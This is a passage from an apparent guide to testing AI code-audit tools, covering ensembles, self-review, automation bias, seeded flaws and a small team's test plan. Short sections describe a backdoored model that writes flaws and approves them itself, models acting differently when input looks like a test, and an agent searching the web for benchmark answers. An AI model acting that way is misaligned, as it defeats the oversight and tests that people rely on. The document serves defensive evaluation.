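Seven of the ten models found more vulnerabilities alone than the group did by voting. The vote mostly averaged out differences in how often the models flagged code, and one model alone got more verdicts right in total than the vote did.

The paper's headline result is more favourable, with the group's accuracy 10 to 12 percentage points above the average model's. That result depends on a threshold of six votes, which was chosen after seeing how different thresholds performed, and on prompts that named the vulnerability in question. With a threshold of seven on the same prompts, the group got 292 verdicts right, no more than the weakest single model. One vote shouldn't matter that much, so somebody should repeat the test before a team relies on it. The group's best F1, 67.2% on flaws spread over several files, is also barely above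 the 67% an auditor would get on a balanced set by calling everything vulnerable.

In one case, a flaw in how Linux handled the recorded size of a directory, only two of the ten models flagged the vulnerable code, so a majority vote would have missed it. Acting on every report would have caught it, but would also have meant acting on all the false alarms from a model like Llama 3 8B.

Gains were also small in a test on smart contracts, programs that manage assets on a blockchain. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner*, fine-tuned five models and tried them on 108 contracts with one known vulnerability each. A model succeeded if one of up to five guesses named the right function and type of flaw. The best single model succeeded on 56% of the contracts. The best voting method reached 60%, about four more contracts, and a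 second only matched the best single model. Every contract was vulnerable, so the test did not measure false alarms.

Most of the failures shared by the vote and the best model were access control flaws. How the votes split may be more useful than the result. Four or five models usually agreed when both the vote and the best model were right, but there was little agreement when both were wrong. A team could therefore send cases to a human reviewer when the models report different flaws. This doesn't help when no model reports a flaw, because there are no findings to compare.

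In *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five open-weight code models and compared several ways of combining them. In stacking, an additional small model learns how to weigh the five models' verdicts. Boosting needs only one kind of model and trains it several times in a row, each time giving more weight to the examples the previous version got wrong.

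On Devign, where nearly half the functions are labelled vulnerable, stacking and boosting both helped a little. Stacking reached 62.5% accuracy, compared with 58.3 to 60.6% for the single models. On ReVeal, where only about 9% are labelled vulnerable, stacking five different models gave a recall of 27%, compared with an average of 29% for the single models. Boosting one model raised recall to 39% on average, but precision fell from 43 to 39%.

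So five different models together did worse than several versions of one model trained to make different errors. Knight and Leveson suggested something similar in 1986, when they pointed out that hardware designers look for common failures and design against them rather than leaving diversity to chance. The exact figures are less reliable, since Devign has many wrong labels and the researchers split old and new code at random. Even the boosted models missed about six in ten of the flaws in ReVeal.

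### When every model lacks the same information

*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) tested 14 models on fixing flaws instead of finding them. The models were given 56 vulnerable Java functions, 15 with real flaws and 41 with artificial variants, and a patch counted only if a test that exploited the flaw no longer worked. The two best models fixed 14 functions each, and all 14 models together fixed 18. Only two flaws were fixed by just one model. Most of the benefit came from choosing a good model, since adding the other 13 gained only four more fixes.

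One of the failures came from the material the models were given, not from their training. A flaw in a graphics library let a crafted image file read other files on the machine. The full repair required changing the code and editing a build file to use a newer version of the library. The researchers had given the models only the function, and none produced both changes. For the same reason, two audit tools that receive the same incomplete extract of a program will tend to miss the same flaws. Giving the second auditor different material, such as the calling code or the design documents, may help more than giving the same material to a different model.

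Shared misreadings also occur among professional teams. Kamba and Sannai (2026), in *SPECA*, report on a contest to audit 11 programs that implement the rules of the Ethereum blockchain. Comparing such programs with each other is a popular way to find errors, but it gives no signal if all of them contain the same misreading. Their AI-assisted audit turned the written rules into a checklist instead. When a check failed in one program, they looked for the same mistake in the others, and 13 of their 17 accepted findings came from this step. Separate teams had evidently made similar mistakes. (Kamba and Sannai blame ambiguous specifications for Knight and Leveson's result too, but Knight and Leveson themselves found no such ambiguity behind their common faults.)

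A team can also use two auditors' findings to estimate how many flaws both missed, as "How to test an audit tool" explains, but the estimate will be too low when the auditors tend to miss the same flaws.

### A model that audits its own code

Errors in writing and auditing code are probably most correlated when the same model does both. The Claude Code team already uses one model this way routinely.

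Suppose a model recognises 80% of the flaws it might introduce, and avoids them while writing. The flaws left in its code all come from the 20% it doesn't recognise, so a second pass by the same model would find almost none of them. Its recall on code written by people could still be 80%. A supplier's recall figure may therefore be a poor guide to how well its model audits code that the model wrote itself, unless the test used such code.

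Having a model audit its own code is worthwhile, but a team shouldn't count it as an independent check. While writing a feature, a model may introduce a flaw that it would recognise if asked to look for one. An agent can also run tests and open other files during the audit.

Two studies suggest ways to improve self-review. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui planted identical errors in language models' own answers and in text from a user, and the models corrected the errors far less often in their own answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at recognising their own summaries also rated them more favourably. Neither study tested code audits, but it is easy to start the audit in a new conversation, leave out the reasoning that accompanied the code, and ask only for vulnerabilities.

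A second supplier matters more when the concern is an attack. If somebody plants a backdoor in one model, that model could write a flaw and then approve it on every pass. An auditor from an unrelated supplier should not respond to the backdoor's trigger, unless the backdoor came from poisoned public training data that both suppliers collected. A second supplier can therefore be worth paying for even if its auditor makes much the same ordinary mistakes and adds little recall.

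### People who review after the AI

Suppose a human reviewer working alone misses 40% of vulnerabilities, and an AI auditor misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the reviewer also misses 40% of the vulnerabilities the AI missed, so 8% of all vulnerabilities get past both. If the reviewer instead misses 90% of the vulnerabilities the AI missed, 18% get past both. The team then pays for a full human review that lowers the miss rate by only 2 percentage points.

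There are two reasons a human reviewer could miss flaws that the AI passed, and they need different remedies. The flaws may be harder to find, in which case more diligence won't help much and the reviewer needs more time, context or expertise. Or the reviewer may search less after seeing a clean report.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) had 29 experts review programs with and without an automatically generated review, and recorded more than 50 hours of their work. Reviewers who started from the automatic review concentrated on the places it pointed to instead of searching elsewhere. They reported more minor issues but no more serious ones, saved no time and were no more confident.

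This is good evidence about attention because the researchers could watch where people looked. But the experiment used lists of findings, and a clean report doesn't point reviewers to any part of the change. They might search the whole change or skip it, and the experiment doesn't show which.

A medical study found larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

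| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the radiologists. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how they would have done with no suggestion. Reading a mammogram also takes much less time than reviewing a code change. Still, the radiologists clearly did worse when the suggestion was wrong, and models have a comparable weakness when they accept other tools' notes.

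Filtering changes with an AI can also make a reviewer more likely to miss the remaining flaws, even if the reviewer ignores the AI's verdicts, because people are bad at finding things that seldom appear. If 100 of 1,000 changes are vulnerable, an AI that misses 20% of the flaws and clears 90% of the sound changes passes 830 changes on to the reviewer. Of these, 20 are vulnerable, or about one in 41, compared with one in ten without the AI. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005) reports that people looking for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage scans missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained a tool and 30% when only 1% did. Code review isn't a visual search, but reviewers who rarely find a flaw probably get bored in a similar way.

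The obvious precaution is to have a person review sensitive code before reading the AI's report, then combine the two lists of findings. This takes longer than checking the AI's findings, so teams are tempted to skip it. It makes most sense for code where the AI has known blind spots, such as authorisation rules. For other code, a human glance after a clean report takes little time, but the team should count it as a small improvement on the AI's miss rate, not as a second full audit.

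### Evidence that does not rest on judgement

Some evidence doesn't depend on how good a model or a person is at judging code. An AI can still help produce it by writing an exploit or a proof that ordinary software then checks.

| Evidence | If it reveals a problem | If it reveals none |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced exploit | The flaw is real in the tested setup | The attempts made so far did not work |
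| Fuzzing (running a program on generated inputs) | At least one input makes the program misbehave | None of the inputs tried caused a failure that the fuzzer can detect |
| Type checking | The code breaks a rule, which may or may not be exploitable | The code lacks the errors that the type system excludes, except in parts exempt from checking |
| Formal proof | A counterexample shows how the code violates the property, but a failed proof attempt settles nothing | The code has the stated property, if the assumptions hold |

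A working exploit is the best evidence that a vulnerability exists, and the Ethereum contest required an executable demonstration for every finding above the lowest category. People still have to decide whether the behaviour it demonstrates matters. The organisers rejected 37 findings from Kamba and Sannai's audit, and 21 of those relied on assumptions about attackers or scope that contradicted the contest's rules.

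Exploits are much weaker evidence that a vulnerability is absent than that it is present. If an exploit stops working after a fix, the fix has closed that route, but Garg and Degiovanni warn that other routes may remain open. A team should keep the exploit as a permanent test and still have somebody read the fix.

Fuzzing gives statistical evidence that faults are absent, but only for inputs like the ones it generated. One of the shared faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment made a program fail on 37 of a million inputs. The program's 200 acceptance tests had about a 0.7% chance of revealing it. Modern fuzzers do much better because they run millions of inputs and steer towards code they haven't reached yet. But attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so a fault that is rare in testing can occur every time in an attack. The fuzzer also needs a way to recognise failure. A crash is easy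 to detect, but a page that shows somebody else's account looks normal unless the team has written down who may see what.

Type checking covers every path through the code, including those that no test reaches. The checker in the Rust programming language, for example, rules out most memory errors except in sections the programmer marks as unsafe. For that class of flaw, a successful check is far more informative than a clean report from an audit model. But type checking can't detect that the code lets a clerk approve a refund they requested themselves, unless the programmer has built that rule into the types.

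A formal proof can cover such a rule if somebody states it precisely. This takes a lot of work, and few projects keep a formal specification up to date as their software changes. The proof also covers only what it states. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with randomly generated programs. One was CompCert, which comes with a proof that most of its translation is correct. They found errors in CompCert's unproven parts but none in the proven part, after about six years of processor time. This strongly supports using proofs, and is a reason to check which part of a product the proof covers.

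A model can safely write the proof if a small, well-tested program checks each step, but letting it write the specification too is riskier. A model that has overlooked the refund rule could leave it out of the specification and then correctly prove that the code meets the specification. So a person who knows the shop's rules has to read the specification, which is usually shorter than the code.

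## How to test an audit tool

Proofs, type checkers and fuzzers cover only part of what an audit tool is supposed to find. For the rest, a team has to measure the tool's judgement by giving it code whose flaws the team already knows. The results should answer four questions:

- What is the tool's recall for each type of flaw, on code like the team's own?
- How often does it raise an alarm about sound code?
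- Does it report the same flaws when it audits the same code again?
- Does it behave in daily use as it did in the test?

No single method answers all four, and each has a weakness that can make a tool look better than it is.

### Seeded vulnerabilities

A seeded vulnerability is a flaw that a tester puts into code on purpose to measure whether an auditor finds it. The tester takes a sound piece of code, removes or alters a security check, confirms that the flaw is real (ideally with a working exploit) and runs the audit. In the shop's refund code, for instance, the tester could delete the line that stops clerks from approving their own requests. The team can make as many seeds of each type as it has time for. It can also run the audit on the original code to measure false alarms.

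Software can do the seeding too. The best-known system, LAVA (2016), plants memory errors in C programs. It runs a program on a sample input and looks for input bytes that hardly affect what the program does. It then picks a point the program reached during that run and inserts code there that corrupts memory if those bytes have a particular value. Finally, it checks that an input with that value causes a crash and that ordinary inputs don't. *EvilCoder* (2020) describes a way to make existing safe code vulnerable instead of adding new code.

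Researchers disagree about whether seeded flaws resemble real ones. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with seeded flaws, using more than 80 years of processor time. Some of the programs also contained real, publicly documented flaws, and the fuzzers found none of the 50. In the network tool tcpdump, they found 59 of 76 seeded flaws and none of the 28 real ones. The seeded flaws mostly lay close to the path a program takes on ordinary input, because LAVA can only plant flaws along the path of its sample run. Newer versions of LAVA plant flaws that are harder to find, but these were still much easier to find than the real ones.

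*Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) tested two leading static analysers on 69 programs, each with one flaw inserted by the bug-injection tool LAVA. Neither analyser warned about any of the seeded flaws. How hard a seed is to find depends on how the auditor works, so recall on seeds is not an estimate of recall on real vulnerabilities. Seeds can still reveal weaknesses, because a tool that misses simple planted authorisation flaws is unlikely to do better on subtle ones.

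Language models can also find planted flaws for the wrong reasons. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) notes that automatically planted flaws have similar structures, which a model could learn to recognise. A model may also remember the original code. In *AttackonCTF* (2026), models found about three in four flaws planted in hardware designs, but they did about as well whether or not they were given the clean original. The researchers suspect that the models were comparing versions rather than analysing the design. Private code is therefore safer to plant flaws in than a famous open-source project.

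The August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used 63 flaws in real C and Java projects (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). The organisers wrote most of them by hand, modelling new flaws on historical ones so that no model could have seen the answers. Ordinary fuzzing still found 34 of the 63 under laboratory conditions, so writing flaws by hand doesn't guarantee that they are hard to find.

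A small team should copy this approach and base its seeded bugs on mistakes its own programmers have made. It should put only one seeded bug in each copy of the code, since Pushkar and colleagues measured lower recall in most languages when a file contained several. A person should confirm every seeded bug, which nobody did in that benchmark.

### Testing analysers by mutation

Programmers have long used a related method, mutation testing, to check their test suites. They make many copies of a program, each with a small fault, and count how many of these mutants the tests detect. Ami, Kafle and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques*, used it to test conventional analysers that look for leaks of private data in Android apps. They planted the same kind of leak at thousands of places in real apps, ran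 the analysers and studied the leaks that the analysers missed.

They traced these misses to 25 undocumented flaws in three analysers. One of them, FlowDroid, didn't handle fragments, a building block that more than 90% of popular apps use. At least 13 research tools used or built on FlowDroid, and none of their papers mentioned the problem. When Ami and colleagues checked seven analysers, each of the 25 flaws appeared in at least two, even where the analysers shared no code. This is more evidence that a second tool often has the same gaps as the first.

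*Why Crypto-detectors Fail* (2021) used mutation to vary how a mistake is written. A detector might catch a program that names an outdated cipher directly but miss one that stores the name in a variable first. Seeds of each type should differ in how they are written and where they appear in the code, because thirty copies of one seed in its most obvious form would test very little.

With a rule-based analyser, an engineer can trace a missed mutant to the missing rule and add it. Nobody can do that with a model's weights, so a team can usually only work around the weaknesses it finds. Even a repaired analyser needs retesting. FlowDroid's developers accepted a fix for the fragment problem in December 2017, but a later version missed the same leaks.

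### The team's own past vulnerabilities

Pairs of vulnerable and patched code test recall and false alarms together. Public collections such as PrimeVul contain thousands of these pairs, but they come from other people's code. A team that keeps records of its security fixes can make pairs from its own code.

In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested a security review agent at Airbnb. They collected vulnerabilities reported by bug bounty researchers, hired testers and the company's own engineers, and kept those that had been fixed in the application's code. From these they built two tests. In one, the agent reviewed the pull request that had introduced the flaw (40 cases). In the other, it searched the repository as it stood just before the fix (49 cases). The agent used the prompts from Airbnb's live system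 and wasn't told whether there was a flaw to find. A second model, GPT-5.5, then used the original report to judge whether acting on the agent's findings would have largely fixed the flaw.

| Model | Flaws found in the pull request (95% interval) | Flaws found in the repository (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (37.5–67.1%) | 61.2% (47.2–73.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20.1–48.0%) | 71.4% (57.6–82.2%) |
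| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (8.7–32.0%) | 36.7% (24.7–50.7%) |

The best model differs between the tasks, so a score from repository scans is a poor guide to how well a tool reviews pull requests. However, the intervals are wide, and after correcting for the number of comparisons, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri regard only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus on pull requests as established.

They also saved a record of every step the agents took, which explains some of the misses. Opus returned an empty list for 12 of the 40 pull requests without opening a single file. Most were tiny changes, such as a one-line edit to a setting, and authorisation flaws often enter through changes like that. The prompt probably contributed, since it included an instruction to prefer missing a theoretical problem over raising a needless alarm. Such records are worth keeping because they can reveal problems in the prompt, which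 a team can change more easily than the model.

This is the most realistic of the methods, but it has several weaknesses:

- It includes only flaws that somebody found. If people and tools have both overlooked a type of flaw for years, the test will overlook it too.
- For the repository test, a language model first checked that each flaw was visible before the fix and gone afterwards, and unclear cases were dropped. This may have removed flaws that models find hard to see, which would make recall look higher.
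- The repository search started from a list of modified files, presumably those the fix had changed. A real scan has no such hint.
- The study measured recall only. Running the agent on the fixed versions as well would have given some idea of false alarms.

A small company may have only a dozen past vulnerabilities, too few for a recall figure. They are still the best models for seeds.

### Flaws disclosed after the training cut-off

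A model can't remember a flaw that became public after its training cut-off, the date when its training data ends. The tester therefore collects vulnerabilities disclosed after that date, retrieves each program as it was before the fix and runs the audit on it. *OpenAnt* (2026) explains that older, well-known public tests such as Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark are probably in the training data of most code models, so a high score on them may come from memory.

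*JavaVulBench* (2026) splits its test set for each model into flaws published before and after that model's cut-off. If a model does much better on the older flaws, memory is the likely reason, although the newer ones may be harder. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) recommends using only later data where possible, but found no sign that the models it examined had memorised PrimeVul. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) used a quick check on a public benchmark, giving three models only the file names of test cases and asking which were vulnerable. The models were right 50 to 52% of the time, so they hadn't memorised the labels.

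An agent can also look up the answer during the test. *SIExBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing leaks of sensitive information, deleted later commits and blocked network access. One model could still search the web through its supplier's servers. It solved 64 cases with this search on and 58 with it off. Testers therefore have to check the supplier's settings as well as their own network.

*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on an old version of wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections, in which people later disclosed 64 vulnerabilities. The researchers' own system found 33 of them using one small model. A scanning system built around OpenAI's Codex found 22, and one built around Anthropic's Claude found 15. All the systems together found 43 and missed 21. The study counted a finding if it was in the right function, even if it described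 the wrong problem, so the systems may have found fewer.

Testing a tool on flaws published after its model's training cut-off requires constant upkeep, because each new model has a later cut-off and may have trained on the flaws used last year. The flaws also come from whatever projects recently published fixes, and their code may be nothing like the team's. The team's own unpublished flaws avoid both problems, provided no supplier has trained on them.

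### Rewrites that should not change the verdict

A team can test its own tool with harmless edits like the ones Risse and Böhme used. The tester renames variables, reorders independent steps or adds code that never runs, then checks whether the verdict stays the same.

The rewriting has to leave the flaw intact. *Beyond True or False* (2026) applied 26 kinds of rewrite to small C++ programs from the Juliet collection. Two people marked the lines that caused each flaw so that they would not be rewritten, and a compiler checked that the rewritten programs were still valid. The researchers avoided real vulnerabilities here because those usually involve several functions, and an automatic rewrite could accidentally remove the flaw. A team testing its own code can reduce this risk by running its existing tests and the exploit on every rewritten version.

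A model's accuracy on unaltered code doesn't predict how it will do on this test. A 2025 survey of AI tools for code, also titled *SoK*, found little correlation between that accuracy and a model's resistance to superficial changes.

To measure how a rewrite affects verdicts, the tester should audit the original code twice, because verdicts sometimes change even when the code doesn't. If 5% of verdicts differ between identical audits and 7% differ after a rewrite, the rewrite had little effect. The test set also needs sound code to expose a model that flags everything, since its verdicts would never change.

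### Repeated runs

To measure stability, the tester audits the same code several times with the same settings and compares which flaws each run reports, because runs with similar counts can report different flaws. Wu and colleagues ran their system ten times on an old version of Pillow, an image library for Python. Each run reported 125 to 147 suspected flaws, but the ten runs together reported 243 different ones, and only 56 appeared in every run. A typical run reported 55% of the total, three runs together reported 76% on average, and five reported 86%.

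In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results over three identical runs. *Agentic Security* (2026), which deals with agents that attack systems to test them, explains why the common suggestion to lower the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are) isn't enough. If an agent makes 200 choices and has at most a 99% chance of repeating each one, two runs will match completely at most about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰).

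Running an audit tool repeatedly separates unlucky misses from blind spots, but a tool can give the same wrong answer every time. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Snyk, tested each of five configurations of Claude five times on each of ten small JavaScript applications. On one application, all 25 runs wrongly reported a database injection in a function that printed the query but never sent it to a database. On the largest application, one configuration missed every path traversal flaw (which lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder) in all five of its runs.

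Snyk scored the models against findings from its own scanner, so the scanner automatically got 100%. Snyk acknowledges that this is circular. In one case, all 25 runs reported a database injection that the scanner had missed, and Snyk thinks the models were probably right. The overall comparison with Snyk's product therefore isn't worth much, but the repeatability figures don't depend on who was right. Of the reports that matched Snyk's list, 85% appeared in all five runs, while half of those that didn't match appeared only once.

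Running a tool more times can't recover flaws that it never examines. Wu and colleagues scanned a version of Pillow in which 21 vulnerabilities were later disclosed. Their software passed only five of these to the model, because the earlier steps had no suitable rule for the rest or filtered them out. In ten runs the model reported four of the five at least once, but a typical run reported only one. A team should therefore measure recall using the same number of runs it will use in practice. If it combines the results of ten test runs but then runs the tool once per change, it will greatly overstate the tool's recall.

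### Hidden flaws in routine work

All these tests take place outside normal work, so the files may be smaller than usual, the descriptions missing or the settings slightly different. To check the live process, a trusted person can plant a flaw in an otherwise ordinary pull request and let the usual tools and reviewers handle it. Airport X-ray systems similarly project images of weapons onto scans of real luggage to test whether the screener reacts.

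Submitting a code change with a planted flaw tests the whole chain, including file selection, filters and the people who read the reports. It can reveal, for example, that the tool found the flaw but a developer dismissed the finding. Because the flaw could ship, the person running the test should use a separate branch that nobody can deploy, or set the merge system to reject that change whatever the reviewers decide. At least two people should know about each planted flaw, in case one is ill.

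The owner of the code has to agree before anyone plants flaws in it to test the live review process. In 2021 Linux maintainers banned the University of Minnesota from contributing after its researchers submitted flawed changes to see whether reviewers would notice. Colleagues should also know that these tests happen, though not when. A small team can plant perhaps one flaw a month without annoying everybody. That is too few to estimate recall, but enough to show whether the live process works roughly as the other tests suggest.

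### How many flaws a test needs

A perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. If a tool misses a share p of all flaws of some type, the probability that it finds every one of n independent seeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

With 30 seeds and no misses, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%. If the tool misses a few, the limit rises quickly:

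| Misses in 30 seeds | Measured miss rate | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 10% | 23.9% |
| 6 | 20% | 35.7% |

The limit applies to each type of flaw separately, so testing ten types takes about 300 seeds. But each limit still has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong can reach about 40%. Being 95% sure of all ten takes about 51 seeds per type, or 510 in total. Most teams don't have the resources for that and should test fewer types, with enough seeds for each.

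These figures are valid only if the seeds are a fair sample of the flaws the team worries about. If real flaws are harder to detect than the seeds, as Bundt and colleagues found for fuzzers, the true miss rate can be well above the limit.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and counting the marked ones in a second catch. The same method works for code with unknown flaws if two auditors examine it independently. Suppose auditor A finds 40 real flaws, auditor B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. B found 20 of A's 40, so B's recall is about 50%. If B's 30 flaws are half of all there are, the total is

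40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The two auditors found 50 different flaws between them, which leaves about 10 unfound. With numbers this small, the total could easily be from 50 to 70.

The estimate is too low if the auditors tend to find the same flaws, as language models usually do. Suppose the code really contains 100 flaws. B's recall is then 30%, but B still finds half the flaws on A's list because both auditors are good at finding the easy ones. The calculation gives 10 unfound flaws when there are actually 50. The two auditors should therefore be as different as possible, for example a model and a person who hasn't read the model's report.

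False alarms, by contrast, inflate the estimate. If 10 of A's findings were false alarms that B didn't share, removing them would lower the estimated total from 60 to 45. Someone has to confirm the findings before calculating the estimate.

A similar formula, called Chao2, works for repeated runs of one tool. If t runs produce Q₁ findings that appear in exactly one run and Q₂ that appear in exactly two, the estimated number still unseen is

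(t − 1) ÷ t × Q₁² ÷ (2 × Q₂)

Wu and colleagues estimated 302 total findings for Pillow, about 59 more than the ten runs produced. That total covers what their system would eventually report, true or false, but not the flaws it can't find, including the 16 known ones that never reached the model. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a low one doesn't show that few flaws remain.

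### What these tests cannot catch

A backdoor with a rare trigger will almost certainly pass all these tests, and the scanners described in "Poisoned and backdoored audit models" don't solve this problem. A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test, which would make its scores poor evidence of how it behaves in use. Hiding flaws in routine work reduces this second problem somewhat but can't rule it out.

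### A test plan for a small team

Suppose six developers run an online shop written in Python and merge about 40 changes a week. Two people approve each change, and a hosted audit tool comments on it. The team wants to know whether a clean report could replace one of the two approvals.

**Sample.** The team chooses the three types of flaw that would hurt it most, which are authorisation, injection and file handling. It then builds four sets:

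| Set | Flaws | Versions to audit |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded flaws, 30 of each type, with the sound originals | 90 | 180 |
| The shop's own past vulnerabilities, before and after the fix | 12 | 24 |
| Python flaws disclosed after the model's cut-off, before and after the fix | 20 | 40 |
| Rewritten copies of seeded flaws | 20 | 20 |

Auditing all 264 versions three times takes 792 audits. That comes to about $800 at a dollar each, though the dollar is only a guess because prices vary so much. Writing and confirming a seed might take 20 minutes, so the 90 seeds would take about 30 hours. Liu and Gao's best prompt lost most of its advantage on new code, so the team writes another 30 seeds for trying out prompts and never uses the main 90 for that.

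Each version goes through the tool as a normal pull request, with an ordinary description and the live settings. A flaw counts as missed unless the report identifies its location and cause. The first of three runs decides the result, because the tool will run only once per change in daily use. The other two show which misses recur.

**Human review.** The team fixes the consequences before it sees any results:

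| Misses in 30 seeds of one type | What a clean report permits |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | One human approval instead of two |
| 2 to 6 | No change, both people still review |
| 7 or more | No change, plus a separate check for this type of flaw |

A change that could contain several types of flaw follows the rule for the worst of them. Two people still review all login and payment code, whatever the tool's score, partly because some backdoors would escape any test. A tool that misses 5% of flaws would fail the first threshold about 45% of the time, and one that misses 10% would still pass about 18% of the time. With 30 seeds, the team can't make both errors rare. The threshold is strict because needless human review does less harm than relying on a weak tool.

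**Blocking a merge.** Findings and failures have different consequences:

- A finding that the tool rates as serious blocks the merge until someone fixes it or closes it with a written reason.
- A missing, incomplete or unreadable audit counts as no audit, so two people have to approve the change.
- If the tool flags more than 9 of the 90 sound originals, its findings become comments that don't block anything until the team has adjusted it.

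The team has to measure recall again after such an adjustment, because stricter filtering also removes real findings. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites a JavaScript benchmark on which models missed over 75% of real vulnerabilities when the researchers kept false alarms very low.

**Retesting.** The team repeats the whole test after any change to the model, the prompt, the connected tools or the rules for choosing files. A model may also change while its name stays the same, since the names that Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri used did not refer to fixed versions. To detect such changes, the team runs a short test every week with 10 seeds of each type, and runs the full test if the tool misses four or more. If the tool still misses only 5% of flaws, the short test leads to a full test in about 6% of weeks. If the miss rate has risen to 20%, a single short test detects the change about 88%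 of the time.

To compare two versions of the tool, the team counts the flaws that only the old one found (lost) and the flaws that only the new one found (gained). If the versions were equally good, five lost and none gained would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Two lost and one gained could easily be due to chance.

The supplier of a hosted tool receives every seed the team submits. The team should make sure the contract forbids training on the seeds, and replace some of them every few months anyway.

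**Records.** For every audit, in tests and in daily use, the team stores:

- the commit and the files that the tool examined and skipped
- the model name, tool version, prompt and settings
- the complete output, and the agent's steps if the tool provides them
- who else reviewed the change, and whether they had already seen the report

The list of seeds and answers belongs in a place that the audit tool can't read.

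### When a test fails

Someone should first check that the tool ran properly. In the AI Cyber Challenge, several systems lost points because they crashed or ran out of disk space, and Zhang, Park and colleagues often couldn't tell such failures from a lack of ability. A refusal or an expired password can produce the same empty report as a miss. If the tool ran properly, the team reruns the failed cases, goes back to requiring two human approvals for that type of flaw and, if the supplier allows it, returns to the last version that passed.

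Then it has to decide which past clean reports it can no longer rely on. That depends on what went wrong:

| Cause | Clean reports to reopen |
|---|---|
| Recall fell after a known change | Those since the change, for the affected type of flaw |
| Recall fell for an unknown reason | Those since the last test the tool passed, for the affected type |
| A blind spot that earlier tests didn't cover | All of them, for that type |
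| A tampered release of the tool | All reports from that release, for every type |
| A suspected backdoor in the model | All reports from that model, starting with changes by outsiders |

The team should start with code that strangers can reach over the internet. It can skip code that is no longer in use and changes that a person reviewed properly without seeing the tool's report.

Suppose the tool fails the shop's weekly test for authorisation, and it last passed a full test ten weeks ago. The shop has merged 400 changes since then, nearly all with clean reports. Sixty of them touched authorisation code, and 15 of those have since been replaced or independently reviewed, which leaves 45 to reopen. Suppose also that 5% of such changes are vulnerable, that the tool's recall has dropped to 60%, and that it clears 90% of sound changes. The formula in "Systematic blind spots" then gives each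 of the 45 a 2.3% risk of being vulnerable, so the team can expect about one vulnerability among them. At half an hour each, reviewing all 45 would take about three working days.

A person or a different tool that has passed the authorisation test should review those 45 changes again, because rerunning the same tool would waste money. Anything they find goes to the developers for repair and into the test set as a new vulnerable–patched pair. The same applies when a customer or an outside researcher reports a vulnerability that the tool missed. One such report doesn't prove that recall has fallen, but the team should write a few similar seeds and check whether the tool misses those too.
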